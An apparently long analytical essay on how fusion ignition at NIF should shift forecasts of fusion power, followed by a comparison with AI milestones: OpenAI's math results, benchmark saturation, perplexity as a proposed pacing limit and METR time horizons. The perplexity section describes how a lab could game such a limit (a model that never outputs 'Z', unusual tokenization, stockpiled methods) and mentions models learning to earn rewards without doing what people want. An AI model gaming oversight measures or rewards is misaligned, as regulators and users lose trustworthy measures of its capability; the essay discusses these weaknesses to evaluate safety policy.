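Without a fair failure rate for fusion announcements, a forecaster has to reason from the milestone itself. How much it should change a forecast depends largely on how likely it seemed beforehand, because a success that everyone expected should change nobody's mind. Over about sixty years, most of physicists' forecasts of ignition were far too optimistic, but the last one, made days before the December 2022 shot, was good.

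### Sixty years of forecasting ignition

The best-known failure is John Nuckolls's estimate that about 1,000 joules of laser energy would be enough. Kim Budil told the Council on Foreign Relations that Nuckolls made this estimate when he first thought of using lasers, but her account combines two calculations made about a decade apart.

In June 1960, weeks before the public heard of the first laser, Nuckolls simulated X-rays compressing a milligram of deuterium and tritium inside a tiny hohlraum. He put in 6 MJ, though he judged that about 3 MJ would have been enough, and got 50 MJ of fusion energy (Nuckolls 2007, *Contributions to the Genesis and Progress of ICF*). NIF ignited its fuel with about 2 MJ, so he was close on the input, but he was much too hopeful about the output. In his simulation 67% of the fuel burned, compared with 4.3% in December 2022, and he later wrote that the thin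 metal shell around the fuel could not have survived the implosion. Few colleagues took the idea seriously as a source of energy, partly because experts expected magnetic fusion plants soon (Nuckolls 1998, *Early Steps Toward Inertial Fusion Energy (IFE)*).

The 1,000-joule figure dates from 1971–72 and a different scheme, in which the laser strikes a bare drop of fuel directly. Keith Brueckner, the scientific leader of KMS Fusion, estimated that a 1,000-joule laser could release 1,000 joules of fusion energy. Nuckolls's group agreed after simulating a perfectly round drop and an ideal laser pulse. But the group found that a gain of 100 would take a megajoule or more of laser energy, and Nuckolls told government officials that a high-gain X-ray implosion would need several megajoules.

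In August 1973, Nuckolls, Emmett and Wood wrote in *Laser-induced thermonuclear fusion* that less than 1 kilojoule might be enough for breakeven, and 100 kilojoules for net electricity with a 10% efficient laser. They added that their predicted gains were probably upper limits. The 1-kilojoule figure was therefore a best case, but it gave Livermore a strong argument for building a 10-kilojoule laser, and people later repeated it as a plain estimate. The OMEGA laser in Rochester fires nearly 30 kilojoules directly at its capsules and has reached a target gain of about 0.02, far short of breakeven.

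Researchers were as optimistic about dates as about energies. In *From KMS Fusion to HB11 Energy and Xcimer Energy*, Mehlhorn (2024) writes that American and Soviet scientists in the 1960s expected breakeven by 1972 or 1973 and net electricity soon afterwards. In 1974 KMS Fusion promised electricity for the grid within ten years, but the company closed in 1993. Mehlhorn, who worked on inertial fusion for almost 50 years, blames this optimism on very limited data and one-dimensional simulations that left out important physics.

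NIF's designers had much better simulations and decades of data from smaller lasers, and they were still wrong. Their models predicted that 1.8 MJ would ignite the fuel, and the laboratory set a deadline of 30 September 2012. After NIF's first experiments, Livermore scientists speculated that a prototype power plant could be running within a decade, according to Power Magazine's *Initial Experiments Meet Requirements for Fusion Ignition*. Laser Focus World's *Will NIF number nuclear fusion among its accomplishments?* reported that by the deadline, the best results were 3 to 10 times short of ignition and the fuel had reached only half the necessary compression. The campaign's best yield, 2.5 kilojoules, was only about 1/700 of the laser energy, so the factor of 3 to 10 presumably refers to the point where self-heating takes over, beyond which the yield should climb steeply.

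After that failure, many people gave up on NIF, and by 2016 even the weapons agency doubted that it would ever achieve ignition. "Many said it was not possible," Budil said at the 2022 announcement, according to *US Department of Energy Details Net Energy Gain from LLNL Fusion Work* (2022).

Specialists had become more confident after the August 2021 shot, even though attempts to repeat it fell short. Cartlidge (2022), in *National Ignition Facility's laser-fusion milestone ignites debate*, quoted Steven Rose of Imperial College London, who saw "every prospect" of breakeven. Michael Campbell of the University of Rochester expected a gain of at least 1 within two to five years, given better targets and hohlraums, and NIF reached it within months.

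### The prediction for the December shot

In late November 2022 a Livermore team finished a numerical forecast for the next attempt. Designers could use ordinary simulations to predict how a capsule should perform, but not how often it would perform that way, because the yield depended on flaws that changed from shot to shot.

*Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team dealt with this. For the August 2021 shot and each of three repeats, they searched for combinations of flaws, such as uneven X-rays or capsule material in the fuel, that would reproduce the measured yield, temperature and shape. The search needed about a million trial runs, too many for full simulations, so the team trained a neural network on about 30,000 simulations to imitate them quickly. The search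 produced a statistical description of what tends to go wrong at NIF. The team then ran a few dozen simulations of the new design, adjusted the network to match them, applied the old flaws to the new capsule and calculated how often the yield would exceed the laser energy.

The team predicted about a 50% chance of ignition and showed the result to the laboratory's leaders a few days before the shot, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition*. An abstract for a talk at Imperial College London also gives "around 50%" and dates the prediction to a week before the shot. The team's full paper, published in *Science* in 2025, gave a higher figure, 74%, as reported in Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success*.

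| Account | Chance of breakeven, August 2021 design | Chance of breakeven, December 2022 design |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, after the shot | 17.3% | 50.2% |
| Kustowski and colleagues, November 2023 | 7% | 48% |
| Abu-Shawareb and colleagues, February 2024 | – | 14 times that of the older design |
| Gizmodo, on the 2025 *Science* paper | – | 74% |

The 74% is almost certainly a later recalculation. Gizmodo writes that changes to the model's physics raised its accuracy "from 50 to 70%", so the improved model probably gives the same shot a higher chance. The 50% figure is therefore the right one for judging how surprising the result was in December 2022.

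The older design's chances are much less certain. If the December design had a 50% chance and this was a 14-fold increase, the August 2021 design had a chance of only about 3.5%, a fifth of the 17.3% that the laboratory first published. The team fired the older design six times without breaking even, but this doesn't show which figure is right, because a design with a 17.3% chance would miss six times in a row about a third of the time.

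One success at even odds is weak evidence that a forecasting method works. Kelli Humbird, who worked on the model, said after the shot that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model." A year later, Kustowski and colleagues wrote in their slides that further shots of the same design had validated the predictions, but they wrote more cautiously in their abstract that later shots "begin to form a validation set".

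Between December 2022 and September 2023 the team fired three nearly identical shots, of which two clearly broke even and one had a gain of about 1. A design with a 50% chance of breaking even would produce two successes in three shots 38% of the time, and one with a 74% chance would do so 43% of the time, so three shots can't distinguish the two figures. A design with a 7% chance would do so only about once in 70 sets of three shots. The new design was therefore probably much better, as the model predicted, but these shots can't show whether the model's percentages were accurate. Kustowski and colleagues also gave chances of 74%, 83% and 93% for three designs that nobody had yet fired. They did not link these forecasts to particular later shots, so NIF's more recent yields can't be used to check them.

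This forecast probably did better than the earlier ones because it went only slightly beyond the data. The new design had 8% more laser energy and a 7% thicker capsule wall than shots the team had already measured. A forecast of a laser power plant has to extrapolate from a gain of 4 to about 100, and from one shot a day to several a second. That makes it more like the forecasts of the 1960s, so it should have wide error bars.

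### One over the prior probability

Suppose that a goal $G$ can't happen without a step $S$. Then the probability of the goal is the probability of the step multiplied by the probability of the goal once the step has happened. Rearranging gives

$$P(G \mid S) = \frac{P(G)}{P(S)}$$

When a step that a goal requires is achieved, the forecast probability of the goal should be divided by the probability the step had beforehand. Laser fusion power fits this rule well because no plausible laser plant could reach the gain it needs without igniting its fuel.

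Suppose two people in 2022 agree that laser fusion has an 8% chance of supplying a grid by 2050 if ignition proves possible. (The figure is only illustrative, and is roughly what six remaining hurdles would give if each had a 65% chance of being overcome.) One person gives ignition a 50% chance, so their forecast for laser fusion power starts at 4%. The other gives ignition a 10% chance and starts at 0.8%. After the shot, the first forecast doubles and the second rises tenfold. Both end at 8% because they disagreed only about ignition.

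The sceptic's tenfold rise amounts to only about seven percentage points, and it leaves the sceptic no more hopeful than the other person. Someone who had given ignition even odds and then quadrupled their forecast for laser power would have to justify the extra factor of two with something besides ignition, such as evidence that lasers were about to become much more efficient.

The rule holds even if the hurdles aren't independent. If ignition makes high gain more likely, a consistent forecaster has already allowed for that in the original estimate. The rule can also reveal inconsistent forecasts. Giving laser fusion power a 20% chance and ignition a 10% chance is inconsistent, because the plant can't be more likely than something it requires.

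The probability to use in the formula is the chance of ignition early enough to leave time for the rest of the work on a power plant in 2050, whether or not it came on 5 December 2022. Livermore's 50% was the chance that one shot would break even, so it is easy to use by mistake. Someone like Rose, who saw "every prospect" of breakeven, might have put the chance of ignition in time at 90%.

With the same 8% chance of laser power given timely ignition, this person's forecast for laser power starts at 7.2%. Success on 5 December raises it to 8%. A failure would have lowered the chance of timely ignition from 90% to 80%, and the forecast for power to 6.4%. The possible rise and fall are equal because the shot had even odds. Anyone who would have dismissed a failure as one bad capsule should therefore not have changed their forecast much after the success.

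Much of the good news had also arrived sixteen months earlier, when the August 2021 shot met the Lawson criterion. According to Cartlidge, Omar Hurricane was calling breakeven "the next public relations event" before it happened. Someone who gave ignition a 30% chance in 2020 might reasonably have raised that to 85% after August 2021. The 2021 shot would then have multiplied their probability by about 2.8, and the December 2022 shot, which got nearly all the headlines, by only about 1.2.

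Delay also matters when a forecast has a deadline. Someone who expected ignition in 2012 and a power plant 25 years later would have predicted a plant in 2037. Ignition came in 2022, so the same 25-year gap moves the date to 2047. Each year that ignition didn't happen, that person should have lowered the probability they gave to a plant by 2040, and the December 2022 result justified restoring only part of what they had taken off.

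The rule fits even better because ignition was a political requirement as well as a physical one. In 1979, during budget negotiations with Congress, the Energy Department decided to put weapons research first and wait for breakeven before deciding on a separate civilian programme. Mehlhorn writes that this strategy still holds, and that missing the 2012 deadline delayed the start of an energy programme. A forecaster who expected that programme should already have treated ignition as a condition for it, so treating the new funding as separate good news would count the same success twice.

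### Routes that do not need ignition

Most people care whether fusion will supply electricity at all, and lasers are only one way to do it. For fusion in general, ignition at NIF is helpful but not necessary. If $p$ is the prior probability of the step, and $r$ is the chance of reaching the goal without the step divided by the chance of reaching it with the step, then the forecast should rise by a factor of

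$$\frac{P(G \mid S)}{P(G)} = \frac{1}{p + (1-p)\,r}$$

If no other route exists, $r$ is zero and the factor is again $1/p$. If the step makes no difference, $r$ is 1 and the forecast doesn't change.

| Prior chance of the step | No other route ($r = 0$) | Goal half as likely without the step ($r = 0.5$) | Goal almost as likely without the step ($r = 0.9$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
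| 50% | 2 | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.01 |

A sceptic's update shrinks the most when the forecast covers magnetic as well as laser fusion. Suppose that both people from the earlier example also give magnetic fusion a 20% chance of supplying a grid by 2050, whatever happens at NIF. The person who gave ignition even odds then starts with a forecast of 23.2% for fusion of either kind, and the sceptic starts with 20.6%. After the shot, both move to 26.4%. The sceptic's forecast rises by less than a third, compared with a tenfold rise for laser power alone.

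Private investors have put most of their money into approaches other than inertial fusion. The Fusion Industry Association's 2023 report, as cited by Mehlhorn, listed 43 companies with more than $6 billion in investment. Only about $300 million, or roughly 5%, had gone into inertial fusion energy, according to slides by Kustowski and colleagues. These shares are a poor guide to each approach's chance of success, partly because inertial fusion companies were newer. But if investors were roughly right about where fusion power would come from, NIF's success should have raised a forecast for fusion as a whole by a few per cent of its value, or perhaps a few tens of per cent for someone who had thought ignition very unlikely.

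The result is also weaker evidence for some laser designs than for others. Campbell thought that commercially useful gains of 50 to 100 would probably require direct drive, not NIF's indirect drive. The December 2022 shot showed that compressed fuel can burn as the theory predicts, but a company that plans to use direct drive still has to ignite its own target.

### Why fission took less time

Nuclear fission is the most tempting precedent, since it went from a first demonstration to the grid in under twelve years. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction, in which each splitting uranium nucleus releases neutrons that split others. On 20 December 1951, an experimental reactor in Idaho generated enough electricity to light four bulbs. The Soviet reactor at Obninsk began sending power to a grid in June 1954, and Britain's much larger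 Calder Hall station followed in 1956. If laser fusion followed the same timetable after the 2022 ignition result, it would generate its first electricity at the end of 2031 and reach the grid in mid-2034.

Fission power developed faster mainly because the chain reaction in Fermi's reactor, once started, needed no outside energy to keep going. A neutron has no electric charge, so a uranium nucleus doesn't repel it, and it can start a fission at room temperature. Two hydrogen nuclei do repel each other, which is why NIF has to supply a huge pulse of energy for every shot and why gain matters for a fusion plant.

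Raising the power was also easy. Fermi's team ran the reactor at half a watt on the first day and at 200 watts ten days later, and stopped there largely because the reactor had no cooling or shielding. Engineers needed a bigger reactor with cooling to go higher. Operators could then raise the power by letting the reaction grow, and hold it steady with control rods. A small share of the neutrons emerges seconds late, which gives operators time to react. By February 1945, a reactor at Hanford, in Washington state, was producing 250 MW of heat, half a billion times as much as the Chicago reactor on its first day. NIF's yield, by comparison, less than tripled in the 28 months after December 2022.

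The rest of a fission plant was closer to existing technology. The fuel sits in solid rods and gives off heat continuously, so water or gas can carry it to an ordinary steam turbine. Uranium can be mined, whereas a fusion plant has to make its own tritium.

The Hanford reactor still surprised its builders in September 1944, when it shut down within days of starting because the reaction was producing a form of xenon that absorbs neutrons. The engineers recovered quickly because they had built in room for about a third more fuel than the physicists had asked for. Designers of a laser fusion plant have no such margin because they lack extra gain.

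Military demand helped fission more than it has helped fusion. The wartime programme needed plutonium, so it built large reactors that ran day and night, which is most of what a power station does. The weapons scientists who pay for NIF want higher yields from single shots. Mehlhorn points out that a future high-yield weapons facility would still fire one shot at a time, while a power plant needs rapid firing and an efficient laser. Progress towards the military goal will therefore help civilian fusion much less than the military work of the 1940s helped civilian fission.

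The precedent is a better guide to the wait after a later fusion milestone. Fermi's reactor continuously released far more energy than was needed to keep it running. The nearest equivalent for laser fusion would be a machine that fires repeatedly and releases perhaps ten times as much fusion energy as it draws in electricity. A first power station about ten years after that would be believable. Cheap power could take longer. Oyster Creek in New Jersey was the first US reactor that a utility ordered because it expected the electricity to cost less than electricity from coal. The order came in December 1963, 21 years after the Chicago experiment.

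### What experts expected before and after

If most specialists already expected ignition, the result should hardly have changed their estimates of when fusion power would arrive, and their public estimates are consistent with this. At most a few months before the December shot, Campbell told Cartlidge he thought a direct-drive facility costing several billion dollars could demonstrate gains of 50 to 100 by the end of the 2030s, but that commercial plants would probably not operate until at least the middle of the century.

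Budil's estimate of a "few decades", given in the week of the announcement, was no more hopeful. Thomas called practical energy from this method "a distant prospect". In 2024, Mehlhorn repeated the existing official target of 2035 to 2040 for a pilot plant.

Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, gave similar dates in September 2026. He was "confident" that a pilot plant could make more electricity than it uses by the late 2030s, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). He expected early plants to need about ten years of testing and thought a commercial reactor was more likely around mid-century. His laboratory specialises in magnetic fusion, so the NIF result probably had little effect on his dates. Alain Bécoulet, ITER's chief scientist, expected experimental machines to produce substantial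 fusion power within a decade, but perhaps for no more than 20 seconds at a time, too briefly for any utility to buy it.

Comparing Campbell in 2022 with Cowley in 2026 is a weak test, because they are different people who work on different kinds of fusion. A better test would follow the same forecasters from before December 2022 to after it. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus make this possible in principle, since they record daily changes in the combined forecast on a question. A question about laser fusion alone, with a fixed deadline, would be the most useful. Forecasts on a question about any kind of fusion should have changed much less, and a brief jump in the week of the headlines would show excitement more than a considered change of mind.

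Companies give much earlier dates than the specialists do. Helion, which compresses its fuel with magnetic fields, says it will supply electricity to Microsoft in 2028, and other companies aim for commercial plants in the 2030s. Fusion start-ups raised $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, more than the $3.3 billion they raised in all of 2025. TechSpot notes that companies find it hard to raise money without a clear route to revenue, which gives them a reason to name early dates. Cowley's dates are more believable for that reason and because he allows time for a pilot plant to run before anyone builds a commercial one. Even his estimate of the late 2030s would give laser fusion little more than a decade to solve its remaining problems.

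## What does an AI milestone measure, and what does it leave out?

People often misread fusion announcements because they don't know which energy input the yield is compared with. AI announcements raise a similar problem, and their inputs are harder to list. A company can truthfully report that its model solved a famous problem but leave out how much computing it used, how many attempts failed and how much people helped.

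Few writers seem to have compared AI and fusion milestones directly. AI Impacts' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems is the Same Scale as OpenAI* probably comes closest, but it compares the companies rather than their results. When it appeared, OpenAI had 770 employees, and Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which is building the SPARC tokamak, had more than 600 and about a fifth of OpenAI's funding. No AI result corresponds exactly to scientific breakeven, because a theorem and the electricity used to find it have no common unit, but it still makes sense to ask what a published figure counts.

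### What does it cost to find a proof?

In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results on open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, including new limits on how densely spheres can pack in high-dimensional space. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000, or $200 each. That is the price of the tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes. It is notional because OpenAI used an unreleased version of its Astra model but calculated the price at the rates it charges for another model, Sol.

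Like target gain, the $2,000 covers only one input. It leaves out the cost of training the model and, apparently, of attempting any other problems the model failed to solve. People at OpenAI also worked with the model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then rewrote each argument in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The announcement gives no cost for this work.

The cost of training is more like the cost of building NIF than the cost of its electricity, because OpenAI pays it once and then uses the model for many other tasks. The price of a single proof can therefore reasonably exclude it. Leaving it out would be misleading only if someone took $200 as the cost of getting such a proof without already having the model.

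Human guidance is an input too. In October, OpenAI released a much larger set of results and said that most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). So for most of these results, nobody steered the search and no team of agents divided up the work. But people chose the problems, and earlier mathematicians had turned them into precise questions, which can be a large part of research.

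These costs matter much less for a theorem than they would for a power source. A power station has to keep producing more electricity than it uses. A proof has to be found only once, and the theorem stays proved whether the search cost $200 or $200 million. An AI result therefore doesn't need anything like a wall-plug gain above 1 to be worth having.

The cost of a result affects what it implies about later ones. A $200 million proof would show that AI can prove such a theorem, but few people could pay for another. At $200, or even $20,000, computing costs would hardly limit how many proofs people look for.

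### 372 results from about 4,000 problems

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts formed 372 groups of related results, some solutions and others partial progress. The model therefore solved or made partial progress on about 9% of the problems.

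OpenAI was more open about its total number of attempts than Livermore, which publishes its ignition shots but no matching total. Headlines still tended to omit the total. TechSpot, Retraction Watch and the Free Press Journal all mentioned the 722 manuscripts in their headlines, but none mentioned the 4,000 problems. Counting manuscripts also makes the release look about twice as large as counting groups does.

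Counting the failures also changes the estimate of computing time. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's "thinking" compute. If the failed attempts took just as long, the model used about 32 hours of that compute for each group of results. It could be more, because a model that finds no answer may keep going until it reaches a time limit. Still, 32 hours is very little computing time for progress on an open research problem.

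The 9% is a poor guide to how the model would do on other problems. The rate would probably be higher on a list with many obscure questions and lower on a list of only the most famous ones. *FrontierMath*, which introduces a set of test problems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that when AI solved earlier problems, it was often unclear whether they were significant or how hard anyone had tried to solve them. A problem can stay open for decades because it is very difficult or because nobody has spent much time on it. Epoch AI therefore chose problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve.

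Another way to avoid a flattering list is to let outsiders choose the problems beforehand, so that a company can't pick ones that suit its model. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians did this with First Proof, a set of ten research problems from their own unpublished work. OpenAI solved five, according to *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* (Harvey, 2026). But five successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%, and an older model solved the problems, so the result can't be compared with October's 9%.

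How much the failures matter depends on the claim. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls AI's autonomous contributions to research mathematics an "existence proof" that AI can do highly significant work in the field. One success is enough for that, just as one shot was enough to show that NIF could exceed breakeven. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further, arguing that for scientific breakthroughs any success rate is transformative and a better rate is "mere icing on the cake". This is persuasive when failures waste little and are easy to recognise, but less so for someone who needs one particular problem solved or can't tell good answers from bad ones.

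OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because they contained errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). That is 0.4% of the release, but the share with errors could be higher, since few people can have read many of the papers by then. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced that the release also included proofs in Lean, which readers can rely on without trusting the company. Where a paper has no such proof, mathematicians have to spend their own time checking it.

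The company also set out procedures for revising and citing the papers and promised better citations and explanations in future releases. A corrected total some months later would be more informative than the number of withdrawals on the first day.

### Is a solved problem a sign of understanding?

On 11 September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that AI companies were harming mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but considered solving a problem only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding.

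The number of solved problems used to be a fairly good proxy for how much mathematicians had learned. Settling a famous conjecture usually took new ideas, which the mathematician then had to explain to colleagues. With AI, a company can obtain a correct proof before anyone understands it, so a rising count no longer shows how much mathematicians have learned.

OpenAI's response to the medallists prompted the creation of the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), according to *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026). Hairer, one of the group's nine members, stressed that it is independent of AI companies and that its members are unpaid. The group asked mathematicians how companies should release AI results and received more than 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) restates the existing norm that a paper's authors understand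 its argument, have checked it and take responsibility for it. It also asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use.

OpenAI consulted the group before the October release but did not follow that last request, because the results came from an internal model. OpenAI had already taken responsibility for the correctness of the ten August results and said that its system had generated the arguments. That meets part of the norm, but a company can vouch for a proof without being able to explain why it works.

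The Oxford mathematician András Juhász disagrees with part of this criticism. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he argues that people should preserve the human ability to understand and explore mathematics, but should not leave problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. He thinks the aim should be to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whoever makes the discoveries.

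There is some evidence that mathematicians can learn from AI proofs. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. By August, according to OpenAI, five papers by outside researchers had built on the work, including one that disproved another conjecture. OpenAI chose this example, and one widely discussed result may not be typical of hundreds released on the same day. But it shows that a proof found by AI can lead to human understanding, even if that understanding no longer comes at the same time as the proof.

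The medallists' criticism of the measure therefore seems right, and so does Juhász's view of the results. A theorem is worth having even if nobody yet understands its proof well, but the number of theorems doesn't measure understanding. Thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard in October took a similar position on computer-checked proofs. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice, with human experts guiding how its libraries develop.

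### Why benchmark scores wear out

AI companies have long measured progress with standard tests as well as open problems. One of the best-known tests is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Companies have since stopped reporting their MMLU scores. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly.

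The last few points on such a test can make progress look smaller or larger than it is. The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1 was under four points, but it closed more than half of the remaining gap to 93%. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post, benchmarks generally show which of two models is better but not by how much. If so, a benchmark can support the claim that a model is the best yet, but it can't show whether progress is speeding up.

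Fusion has an advantage over AI in that its gain figures can be compared as ratios. A target gain of 3 means twice as much fusion energy per unit of laser light as a gain of 1.5, even if one disagrees with counting only the laser energy delivered to the target. Some AI researchers want a measure that allows similar comparisons and can still register progress as models improve.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

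On 30 November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would need safeguards in place before each increase, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Such limits require a way to measure ability, and OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested one eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026).

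Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model practises predicting the next token in a huge body of text. Researchers then test it on text it has not seen. If the model gave probability $q_i$ to the token that actually came next at position $i$, then over $N$ tokens its loss and perplexity are

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln q_i \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

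The loss $L$, also known as log-perplexity, is lower for better predictors and would be 0 for a perfect one. OpenAI reported a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). On the usual convention, these figures mean that the typical (geometric mean) probability a model gave to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

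The main argument for the measure is that this small-looking change accompanied an enormous change in what the models could do. The measure has also lasted while many benchmarks became obsolete, as *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out. It can also show a change of pace. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted a trend to 13 OpenAI models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

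Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. But nobody has a theory that links these values to particular abilities. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that no one had predicted which abilities would appear where on the scale. NIF's planners, by contrast, had calculations suggesting that yield would climb steeply near a target gain of 1.

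The measure also comes from the company it would be applied to, since OpenAI calculated the losses on a small set of text from its own codebase. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Losses are also hard to compare between companies, because models divide text into tokens in different ways. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think this is the easier problem to solve, and suggest in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a third party could make a shared test set fairly easily.

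### What perplexity leaves out

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published his own company's losses and called the measure an excellent research tool, but saw serious drawbacks in using it as a limit. Most importantly, it ignores reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model attempts tasks such as writing code and learns from rewards.

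The table shows how much that can matter. Its figures come from Kaplan's reply, as reported in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* by the Chinese commentator 极客慢生活 (2026). The capability score is Anthropic's internal index of overall ability.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

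The first three models have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz also notes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Someone who tracked only perplexity would have missed most of the progress in those years, including the arrival of models that reason before they answer.

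Kaplan's evidence also has a boundary problem, because Anthropic built the index he uses to show what perplexity doesn't measure. But his argument doesn't depend on the exact scores, since few people would dispute that o3 was more capable than GPT-4o.

Even as a measure of prediction, perplexity can be worse for the model that is right more often. Suppose two models each predict which of two tokens comes next. The first always gives its top choice a probability of 60% and is right 80% of the time, so its loss is about 0.59. The second always gives its top choice 99% and is right 85% of the time, but its loss is about 0.70 because each confident mistake adds so much to the loss. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) derives the general rule that a more confident model must also be sufficiently more accurate to get a lower perplexity. This should matter less for models whose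 confidence roughly matches their accuracy.

Deliberate manipulation is a bigger concern for a safety limit. Companies usually want a benchmark to make their model look better than it is, but under a perplexity limit they would want it to look worse. Larsen and colleagues describe a highly capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, so a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite. An auditor would notice such a crude trick, but might miss unusual training data or a new way of dividing text into tokens. The auditor might also be unable to tell whether a change was a trick, because a company could have good technical reasons to train a model on something besides predicting the next token.

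A limit could also change what companies work on. Kaplan worries that they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own because a model can learn to earn rewards without doing what people want. Meanwhile, companies could keep discovering better pretraining methods and save them for later. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang, because models' abilities could jump if a company broke the limit or the limit were relaxed.

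The two companies disagree less than these objections suggest. Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and he acknowledged that perplexity doesn't account for advances outside pretraining. Kaplan offered to work on shared measures. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had proposed three: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. These are closer to the risks that a limit is meant to control, but they would be harder for outsiders to check than a single number.

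Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit because it would slow development somewhat and could improve over time. That seems reasonable if the limit also covers what models can do after reinforcement learning. It would also need an independent judge, and Pachocki's essay does not name one. A National Academies committee set NIF's definition of ignition 25 years before the December 2022 shot, so Livermore could not choose a new threshold once it knew what its laser could do.

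## Does an AI milestone show that practical use is near?

After a fusion record, engineers still have to invent most of the power plant. A program that sets an AI record is already close to being a product, and its owner can offer it to customers over the internet. The delay before practical use may therefore seem much shorter for AI than the decades between fusion ignition and electricity.

For some work, an AI milestone does show that practical use is near. A mathematician who wants a proof can use one as soon as a computer has checked it. But most employers need a system that succeeds nearly every time on tasks that nobody has simplified beforehand, and a single success is weak evidence that a system can do this.

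### How long a task can AI finish?

The best-known measure of progress on longer work comes from METR. It gives AI agents more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to do most of the same ones. The time the professionals need serves as a measure of difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how its researchers then fit a curve for each model, which can be written as

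$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h_{50})^{k}}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, and $k$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, $h_{50}$, is the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is shorter, by a factor of $4^{1/k}$. Neither is the time the AI spends working, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

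GPT-5, from summer 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. On the same curve, its 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, so this figure only illustrates how fast the usable task length shrinks as the required reliability rises. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* therefore recommends using the 80% figure to decide how much work to hand over without review.

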